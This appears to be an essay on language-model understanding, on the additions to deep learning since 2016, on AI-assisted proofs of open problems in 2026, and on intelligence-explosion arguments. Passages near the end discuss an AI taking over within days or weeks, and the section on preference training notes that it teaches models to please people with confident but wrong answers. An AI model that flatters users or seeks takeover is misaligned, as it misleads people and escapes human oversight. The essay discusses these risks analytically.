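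The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that the catapult is a great idea, because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not work out a useful answer, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Searle's argument depends on what the man in the room is aware of. Nothing here depends on consciousness, and the octopus may be as conscious as anyone. It fails because of the data it learned from. The argument runs roughly as follows:

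1. The meaning of a sentence lies in its relation to something outside language, above all to what the speaker wants to communicate.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form, which is the words as strings of characters.
3. Nobody can learn how two things are related from data that contain only one of them.
4. Therefore, a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all published Java programs but never shown what any of them does when it runs. They argued that it would be unfair to expect this model to work out a program's output, because nothing in its data connects the code with its effects.

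The following year, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by probability. A stochastic parrot combines pieces of language it has seen before according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to what they mean.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because one side of a relation can carry a lot of information about the other. The Othello network, for instance, learned to represent the board from nothing but the names of squares. English text carries much more information of this kind, since people wrote it to describe the world. The bear is also no longer a good example. GPT-2's replies to A's request were no real help, but today's chatbots give sensible advice, although, unlike the octopus, they were trained on a great deal of text about bears.

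The argument also covers fewer models than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning if its data included more than form, and leading models now also learn from pictures, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Keller and Eisenmann object more generally to judging what a model can do by how simple its training objective is. The objective determines which outputs count as success, but not how the network produces them. Natural selection, for example, selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who can do algebra.

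### Meaning from other concepts, and from other speakers

Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They think a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. To know what a postage stamp is, you have to know about letters, payment and the post office. Someone who knew all this but had never seen a stamp would have most of the concept, far more than someone who could only recognise stamps by sight. A language model could learn many of these relations from text. Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states are related, so we have to examine those states rather than judge from its training data or objective alone.

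Their view also conflicts with Searle's general claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, because they hold that the right relations among internal states would already provide some meaning.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected the word "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same way, but their words would have referred to different liquids. If this is right, a word's conceptual role, meaning its relations to other concepts, doesn't determine what the word refers to.

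Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), offer an answer for this part of meaning, drawing on Putnam and Saul Kripke's idea that words refer to things partly through other speakers. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm" because they picked up the word from a community in which somebody can tell the difference. Likewise, you can talk about Aristotle without having met him because a chain of speakers connects your use of the name to the man.

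Training text has the same kind of history, because people wrote it and used its words to talk about real things. If ants happened to trace the name "Aristotle" in the sand, by contrast, the marks would refer to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that the training data are more than form, and that a model's words may refer for the same reason ours do. They leave this open because it is unclear what a speaker has to do to join the chain. A person who uses a name usually intends to refer to whoever others meant by it, and it is debatable whether a model has such intentions.

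### A test with invented languages

The claim that models only parrot text is easier to test than the claim that they cannot learn meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the first claim, that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a model writes. They gave models descriptions of invented languages whose rules conflict with the patterns of ordinary text, but no examples of correct output. A model that only continued familiar patterns should make mistakes, because those patterns usually lead to wrong answers.

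The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, and Qwen3, running Qwen3 both with and without reasoning before it answered. Each of these five configurations attempted each of seven tasks 50 times independently. The models were far from the best available in 2026, which makes their successes more telling and their failures less so.

In the simplest group of tasks, the models wrote stories of about 20 sentences. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed pairs of letters that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story. A third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the list.

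| Model | Ordinary prompt | Pairs listed, English story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figures for the first three models exclude text that was not part of the story. If the models had simply echoed unusual letters from the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. They were very different in four of the five configurations, so the result depended on the role the prompt gave the letters. However, the measure only counts letters, so a meaningless page of rare letters would also score well.

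In another pair of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb with the ending "-qw" beside each main verb, as in "She opened singqw the window" (an invented example). One version of the instructions also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, whereas neighbouring verbs in ordinary text tend to have related meanings. All the models chose less closely related verbs when instructed to, although they then marked fewer verbs correctly.

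The translation tasks were the hardest, with 15 or more rules to combine. In one of them, verb endings change their meaning between two invented systems:

| Tense | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

A model that copied "-jx" from a present-tense verb would put the verb in the past. All five configurations came closer to the correct translations than random strings did. In a harder task, the answers consisted mainly of numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and GPT-4o had 0.06, while OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally got a translation exactly right.

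To check whether the models could have seen these languages before, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 telling phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also used a program that predicts the next word by counting sequences in such collections. For 11 of 12 versions of the translation prompts, it predicted no part of the right answer. Nobody can check all of GPT-4o's training data, but memory is a poor explanation for the models' results.

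The experiment therefore counts strongly against the idea that surface patterns explain everything. Zimmerman and colleagues describe their finding as abstraction guided by meaning, and say explicitly that it is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding or of reasoning. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, because most of the models had received further training to follow instructions. Llama 3, the only one that had mainly learned to continue text, did worst, although it showed some signs of following the rules. Searle would not accept the result as evidence of understanding, since a man with a good enough rule book could translate between invented languages without understanding either.

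### Melanie Mitchell in 2018 and 2026

In November 2018, Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that AI had hit "the barrier of meaning", a phrase she took from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. In one of her examples, Google Translate translated "I put the pig in the pen" into French using the word for a writing instrument. She thought such errors came from a lack of understanding, and that to overcome it, the field would probably have to turn away from ever larger networks and data sets and return to studying the nature of intelligence.

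Larger networks and more data have since eliminated most errors of this kind. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an interview published by Quanta Magazine in August 2026, Mitchell said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI this far. She now considers it creative when a model solves an old mathematical problem by connecting two areas of mathematics. But she still thinks models work very differently from people, and that researchers are too quick to trust models' test scores.

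Mitchell's favourite warning is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. Asked for 14 plus 12, he would tap his hoof 26 times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner, or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was reading a signal that people unconsciously gave with their faces when he reached the right number. Mitchell described a similar case in which an AI system answered questions about scientific diagrams. It could still answer when researchers withheld the diagrams, because it could infer the answers from the wording of the questions.

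She no longer treats understanding as a single thing that machines lack. She told Quanta Magazine that a visiting philosopher had distinguished 25 types of understanding, and that she was not sure there was any one notion of real understanding. A model may write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when people ask questions about it, so it understands the story in one respect but not in another. She suggested that deep understanding might mean doing well in many respects. This position is more useful than her earlier one because researchers can test each respect separately.

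### What an experiment can decide

Experiments can show whether a model follows rules it has not seen before, whether it represents what a text is about and uses that representation, and whether training on text leaves particular gaps. They can also show whether adding pictures or a robot body fills those gaps. Several claims about meaning had testable consequences, including Bender and Koller's claim about the bear, and the evidence has mostly contradicted the sceptics.

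Even if a model trained only on text passed every test anyone could devise, Searle's argument would still apply to it. Piantadosi and Hill would say that its words had meaning if its concepts were related in the right way, and Mandelkern and Linzen would ask whether it counted as a member of the community whose words it used. They could agree about every output and internal state and still disagree about whether the model understood. Popescu-Belis (2026) says in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* that whether chatbots truly understand language "all depends on the criteria defining understanding".

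The criteria for understanding must also give sensible results for people. If understanding a word required having perceived the thing it names, nobody would understand "electron", which is why Harnad required direct contact only for basic words. If right answers were enough, a large enough table of stored replies would count as understanding everything in it. Reasonable people can disagree about criteria between these extremes.

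## What was added to the networks of 2016

The critics of 2016 also made the engineering claim that neural networks would not reach human-level intelligence until someone added ingredients that more training could not supply. Engineers have since added a good deal to the networks, so we can check whether the additions were new kinds of machinery or more deep learning.

### Ten concerns and a count of missing ideas

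Gary Marcus drew up the best-known list of what was wrong. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, set out ten concerns.

| Concern | Marcus's example or reason |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People grasp "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21, from the definition alone |
| Learns superficially and transfers little | A program trained on the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle |
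| Has no natural way to represent hierarchy | Sentences contain clauses inside other clauses |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" have different consequences |
| Is opaque | Nobody can read off what millions of weights stand for |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | PhysNet learned about falling towers without being given Newton's laws |
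| Does not separate causation from correlation | Taller children know more words, but growing does not teach them words |
| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends predicted flu well at first, then missed the 2013 peak |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | A network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle |
| Is hard to engineer with | Nobody can guarantee how a trained part will behave on new data |

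Marcus traced many of these problems to networks doing badly outside the range of their training examples, like the one that could copy even numbers but not odd ones. He wanted to keep deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. He mainly proposed combining it with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols. The equation F = ma, for instance, gives the right force even for masses and accelerations that nobody has tried. Networks would handle perception, and symbolic systems would handle inference and abstraction.

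Marcus also considered unsupervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a network predicts the next frame of a film. He thought it useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Next-word prediction, which is learning of this kind, has since produced a large advance in open-ended inference, and today's models can easily explain what John promised. Marcus also expected that unsupervised learning would not make the networks easier to interpret or debug, and he was largely right about that.

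The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach estimated that people still had to understand between 12 and 200 "regularities like backpropagation" to reach human-level AI, according to *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* (Grace, 2016). He based the estimate on the known gaps in the field's knowledge and on the complexity of the human genome. If researchers found one regularity a year from 2016, they would finish somewhere between 2028 and 2216, a range too wide to be much use for forecasting. Bach also assumed that they would have to understand how a mind represents things and how its parts fit together. A reader objected in the comments that aircraft outperform birds, although nobody needed to copy a bird to build them.

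### The bet on existing methods

Also in November 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the opposite possibility in an essay called *Prosaic AI Alignment*. By "prosaic AGI" he meant AGI that people could build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought a large network might reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thinking. Simple mechanisms such as attention and memory might supply the rest, and reinforcement learning could train the combination. Christiano argued that safety researchers should prepare for this outcome because it was possible and they could already study systems of that kind. He did not say it was the most likely outcome.

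Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a historical argument for the same bet in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers had built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computing power later overtook those programs. Sutton expected the pattern to continue because computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys about 1,000 times as much computing after 20 years, while the knowledge a researcher built into a program does not grow.

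Four successes don't prove a general rule, and the designers of the winning vision networks did build in some knowledge, namely that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Sutton's lesson also leaves room for symbols, because the two general methods he recommended were learning and search, and a chess program that searches through legal moves is a symbolic system. Sutton and Marcus disagreed mainly about how much human knowledge engineers should build in.

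### Changes to the network and its training

Most language networks of 2016 were recurrent, so a detail in the first word had to survive 999 updates of the running summary to affect the thousandth. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google removed the running summary. Their design, the transformer, computes three vectors at each position in the text: a query, q, for what the position needs, a key, k, for what it has to offer, and a value, v, for the content it passes on. Position i then gives position j the weight

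wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is how many numbers each query holds. It adds up the values with these weights, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, and uses the result to update its own vector. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Memory networks used the same kind of lookup, but a transformer performs it for every word, many times in each of many layers. The thousandth word can draw on the first in a single step. Since no position depends on a summary from the one before, a graphics processor can train on all thousand positions at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 words to 50 million for 10,000.

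The transformer is still a deep learning network. Backpropagation sets its weights, and nobody built any grammar into it, although Marcus had thought that networks needed a way to represent hierarchy. It does make one symbolic operation easy, copying whatever is in one position to another. An induction head can do this even with an invented label such as "dax". This is close to using a variable, which Marcus's small network could not do with the last digit of a number.

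Increased scale is also part of deep learning. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had 60 million weights, and GPT-3 had almost 3,000 times as many. Prediction error fell as networks grew, in line with the scaling laws.

A model that has learned only to predict text may continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Training on human preferences corrects this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the method on a simulated figure, which learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better. For language models, people compare two answers, A and B. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, such that

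P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because without it the language model would drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

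In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. This method is also deep learning, with a new kind of data. It brings in human judgement without anyone writing rules, but it also teaches a model to please people, who sometimes prefer answers that are confident but wrong.

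### Written reasoning, checkable answers and tools

A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes. To give the product of 37 and 24 at once, it must do all the work in one pass through its layers. If it first writes 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148, it can read both results back and only has to add them to get 888. In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google got models to write out such steps by putting worked solutions in the prompt instead of bare answers. This raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest language model, from 18% to 57% on school-level word problems.

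Written reasoning is partly symbolic, because its intermediate results are symbols that later steps operate on. But the same network writes and reads these symbols, so no separate program applies rules to them. Marcus had expected inference to need a different kind of machinery.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made this reasoning much better. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer is known, and a simple program checks the final answers. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each solution gets the score

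(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two solutions out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method works only on problems the model already solves occasionally.

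DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 16% to 71% on a hard American school mathematics contest this way. Nobody showed it how to reason at length, but its solutions grew longer and it began to recheck its steps. The learning is deep learning, and the grader is a small symbolic program used only during training.

Tools are a fully symbolic addition. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the prompt. For mathematics the most important tool is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms and from theorems already proved. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, a person can write them as 2m and 2n and add them to get 2(m + n). A human reader will accept that at once, but Lean also requires the rule that allows the 2 to be taken outside the brackets,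 which is in a shared library called Mathlib. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message, and the model can try again.

Christiano's sketch was very close to what engineers built: a large network with attention, written notes that serve as memory, and reinforcement learning. Bach's estimate is harder to judge. The six additions here are half his minimum, but someone else could divide the same work into 20, and people still disagree about whether today's systems are at human level. Marcus was right that deep learning would need supplements, but some of them were more deep learning, and these brought most of the progress in open-ended inference.

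### Three proofs from late 2026

Open mathematical problems are a good test of what these systems can do, because no training text contains the answers and a computer can check a formal proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that it can. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. Formal verification took another 17 hours. Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent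 Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes it as the claim that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If true, it limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula overestimates this by about 130. Under the hypothesis, the error there must be less than 550, and similar limits hold for larger numbers.

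In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed to prove it but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November Alpöge announced a full proof that he had found with Claude by a different route, and released it only as Lean code.

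Nobody could have read the 17 million lines of code in a day, but volunteers could run them. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later, after using two independent tools to confirm that the code proved the right statement and several separately written checkers to confirm that the proof was valid.

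The invariant subspace problem is about transformations of vectors. If a transformation doubles the horizontal part of every vector and triples the vertical part, vectors on the horizontal axis stay on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In a finite number of dimensions (two or more), with complex numbers allowed, every linear transformation has an invariant subspace. The problem was whether this also holds for bounded transformations of Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, where the subspace must also be closed, meaning that it contains its own limits. Trivial cases such as the whole space do not count.

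On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample in a five-page paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that Claude built the transformation as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces. On 5 November, Claude had read a construction that OpenAI had used for an easier version of the problem, which kept its blocks separate. Claude instead linked copies of a block through small disturbances. An internal research model had the proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing.

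### How much people and Lean contributed

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He thought current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written by hundreds of people or more. He compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

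Alpöge's own account supports the point about guidance for the earlier part of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, how long to make a chain of constructions that the argument depends on.

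The invariant subspace proof is much harder to credit to human guidance, because the model found the argument and people checked it and improved the presentation afterwards. The model built on earlier work, as human mathematicians do, and the construction it had read came from another company's AI results. The proof shows that current AI can settle a famous problem without a mathematician directing it step by step. It does not refute what Marcus said about Riemann, since he was writing about a different problem, ten days before the proof appeared.

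Lean's contribution also differed. If a model writes each line of a proof correctly 99.9999% of the time, its chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake is about 1 in 24 million. A proof as long as Alpöge's is therefore practically impossible unless something catches errors along the way, as Marcus rightly stressed. But people can check a five-page paper by reading it. With Navier–Stokes, the formal check came after the search, so Lean was not the source of that proof either, though it may have helped train the model.

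The companies have published too little to show how much it contributed. When OpenAI released hundreds of other results in October, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had not described the procedure or the failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify.

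These systems are hybrids, as Marcus had recommended in 2018, but he had expected the symbolic systems to supply the inference and abstraction. In these proofs the network came up with most of the ideas, and the symbolic system checked them. Lean lets people accept a proof without trusting the network that wrote it. This deals with one of Marcus's ten concerns, but only in mathematics, since no program can certify in the same way that a lawyer has negotiated a good contract.

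The comparison with Deep Blue is strongest here, because training on checkable answers may improve a model mainly where answers can be checked. It is poor in another respect, since Deep Blue was a chess machine with chips designed for that purpose, while Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions about medicine. Sutton had used the same match to make the opposite point, citing Deep Blue's success with massive search as an early case of a general method beating human knowledge of the subject. The Riemann proof partly supports both views, because it used an enormous amount of computing and also a library of existing human knowledge.

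### Proofs that people cannot follow

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to such results for another reason. A traditional proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and build on, and that any of them can in principle check for themselves. A formal proof makes every step explicit so that a machine can check it, but people may not be able to follow it. If nobody can, mathematicians learn that the theorem is true without learning why, and De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should show them why.

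This is a serious complaint about what the Riemann proof offered its readers in November 2026. It does not tell us whether Claude understood the mathematics. A program with no understanding can produce a proof that anyone can follow. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search for a counterexample to a conjecture of Leonhard Euler from 1769, and it found

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

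Anyone with a calculator can check this, but the computer had only tried combinations of numbers. Conversely, a mathematician may understand a subject deeply and write papers that nobody else can read.

We have to look at how Claude worked to judge whether it understood. It chose a suitable length for the chain in the Riemann proof and adapted a construction from an easier problem to a harder one. This is strong evidence of behavioural understanding, because nobody had solved these problems before, so Claude could not have stored the answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the opposite view in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), then had to add a note explaining that the title was ironic. The proofs are only indirect evidence of model-based understanding, and they do not affect Searle's argument.

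The complaint about readability applies to some of the proofs more than others. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) notes that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction. For the Riemann proof, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that puts the argument in classical terms. It is still incomplete and rests on 13 statements that it does not prove outright. A finished guide would let mathematicians follow the proof, but it would not change what Claude did or did not understand when it helped to find it.

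## From human-level AI to superintelligence

A machine that could do everything people can do could also do AI research. Some people in 2016 therefore expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, perhaps within days. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research, so we can check part of this argument against evidence.

### The last invention

The argument is much older than deep learning. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

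"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, that machine designs one that is 5% better again, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An intelligence explosion also requires the gains to stay large.

### Effort divided by resistance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the difficulty of improvement part of the argument. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

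rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

A system's intelligence, I, grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R, where O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply most of the effort. As the system becomes more intelligent, it can supply more of it, so O grows with I.

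Suppose the system does all the work, so that O equals I, and that intelligence and resistance both start at 1 in invented units, with time in years. The outcome then depends on how resistance changes as intelligence grows.

| Each time intelligence doubles, resistance | Intelligence after 5 years | Intelligence after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| halves | infinite after 1 year | – |
| stays the same | 148 | 22,026 |
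| rises by 41% | 12 | 36 |
| doubles | 6 | 11 |
| quadruples | 3.3 | 4.6 |

If resistance stays the same, the formula becomes dI/dt = I, which is exponential growth. If resistance doubles whenever intelligence does, it becomes dI/dt = I/I = 1, so the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year even though it keeps getting better at improving itself. If the formula gives an infinite result, it no longer describes anything physical.

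Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objected that Bostrom had overlooked the possibility that a system becomes harder to improve as it grows more intelligent. This might well happen, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Benthall also argued that a program cannot improve its predictions indefinitely just by rewriting itself. Rewriting can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until they reach the limit of its hardware. After that, it has to get better hardware or better data from the outside world.

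These limits are real but may be a long way off. Children learn a language from about one ten-thousandth as many words as Chinchilla was trained on, so models could probably use data much more efficiently.

### Copying, speed and memory

Shakirov had simpler reasons to expect a short interval. A student soon forgets what was in an exam, whereas a program can save its state just before the exam and reload it whenever a similar problem comes up. Programs can also be copied instantly, and networks already labelled images about 1,000 times as fast as people. Shakirov argued that an AI with these advantages could study all the books and recorded lectures on psychology, practise on thousands of people at once and become a great psychologist. It could become a great scientist or politician in the same way.

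Machines had these advantages well before human-level AI. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why a machine would reach human level before reading most of the internet. Developers have an incentive to use any easy advantage as early as they can, so it may not be left to provide a sudden boost later. Language models, for example, were trained on more text than any person could read while they were still bad at simple reasoning.

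The value of extra copies also depends on how well they work together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this game as evidence that one good mind can beat many that communicate slowly. The game also suggests that 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would achieve much less than 10,000 times what one would.

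### From chimpanzees to people

Shakirov also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found chimpanzee-level AI as worrying as human-level AI. The step from chimpanzee to human took "only a blink of an eye" on evolutionary time scales, and Karpathy suspected that engineers might also overshoot human level easily.

Yudkowsky developed this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The human cortex has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but people can do far more than four times as much. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans also did not take ten times as long as the step before it. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down.

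Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees, however, comes from what people have learned from one another. Humans with brains like ours lived for at least 100,000 years before anyone invented writing. The comparison shows that a modest change to the brain can make a very large difference to what a species eventually achieves, but not that the achievements will follow quickly.

### How far expertise can go

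Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, used research on human experts to examine whether there is much room for improvement above the best people. Experts develop detailed mental models through practice, but practice helps only if they find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters get quick, clear feedback and become very good, while stockbrokers and parole officers get much less and tend to perform badly.

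Some things are hard for anyone to predict. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow with time, so forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. Sotala accepted such limits but doubted that people were close to them, and cited a forecasting tournament about world events. The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome. Someone who gives 80% to an event that then happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

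In the first year the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year the best had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, although most of the questions were outside their areas of expertise.

When people imagine how a situation will develop, they typically consider about three causes and six steps, while computer models can include thousands of variables. Sotala therefore expected machines to predict better than people. The width of the birth canal and the energy that brains use limit human intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level those limits allow.

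This is a good reason to think that people are below the limit, but we can't tell how far below, because the tournament only compared people with other people. Sotala also thought an AI could plausibly take over within days or weeks, partly because it could get feedback from recorded conversations and published papers without waiting for new events. Such feedback would work better for mathematics or programming than for physics, which Sotala agreed would probably need new experiments.

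### Chollet's bottlenecks

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017).

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats guessing on average over all possible problems. But that average includes worlds with no regularities. Suppose a coin has come up heads 1,000 times. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with tails, so a learner that gives every sequence equal weight will never consider heads more likely than tails. In the real world, a learner that expects patterns to continue does much better. Aaronson also thought the theorem was useless as an argument against general intelligence.

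Chollet also pointed out that the most intelligent people do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all very similar, so the differences in intelligence among people show little about what other designs could do. No person could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the champions, but AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to do so in three days by playing against itself.

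Chollet's best argument was that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He made it in *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an AI Podcast interview in which he accepted that systems can improve themselves. His main example was science, which he thinks has advanced at a steady pace. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but mostly blamed human bureaucracy, which a single AI would not have.

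Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress might be 50 times as fast. We can work out what this assumes. Let f be the share of research time that people spend waiting for experiments, and suppose that the waiting does not get any shorter. Then

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/1000)

Progress is 48 times as fast if f is 2%, 10 times as fast if f is 10%, and only twice as fast if f is 50%. Yudkowsky's guess therefore holds only if waiting takes up no more than about 2% of the original time. He expected the faster researchers to choose smaller, quicker experiments, which would help, but results from small experiments do not always hold for large models. Even so, a tenfold speedup would mean a decade of progress in a year.

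### Hanson's case for gradual growth

The economist Robin Hanson accepted that machine intelligence would transform the world but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how. In 2008 they debated whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

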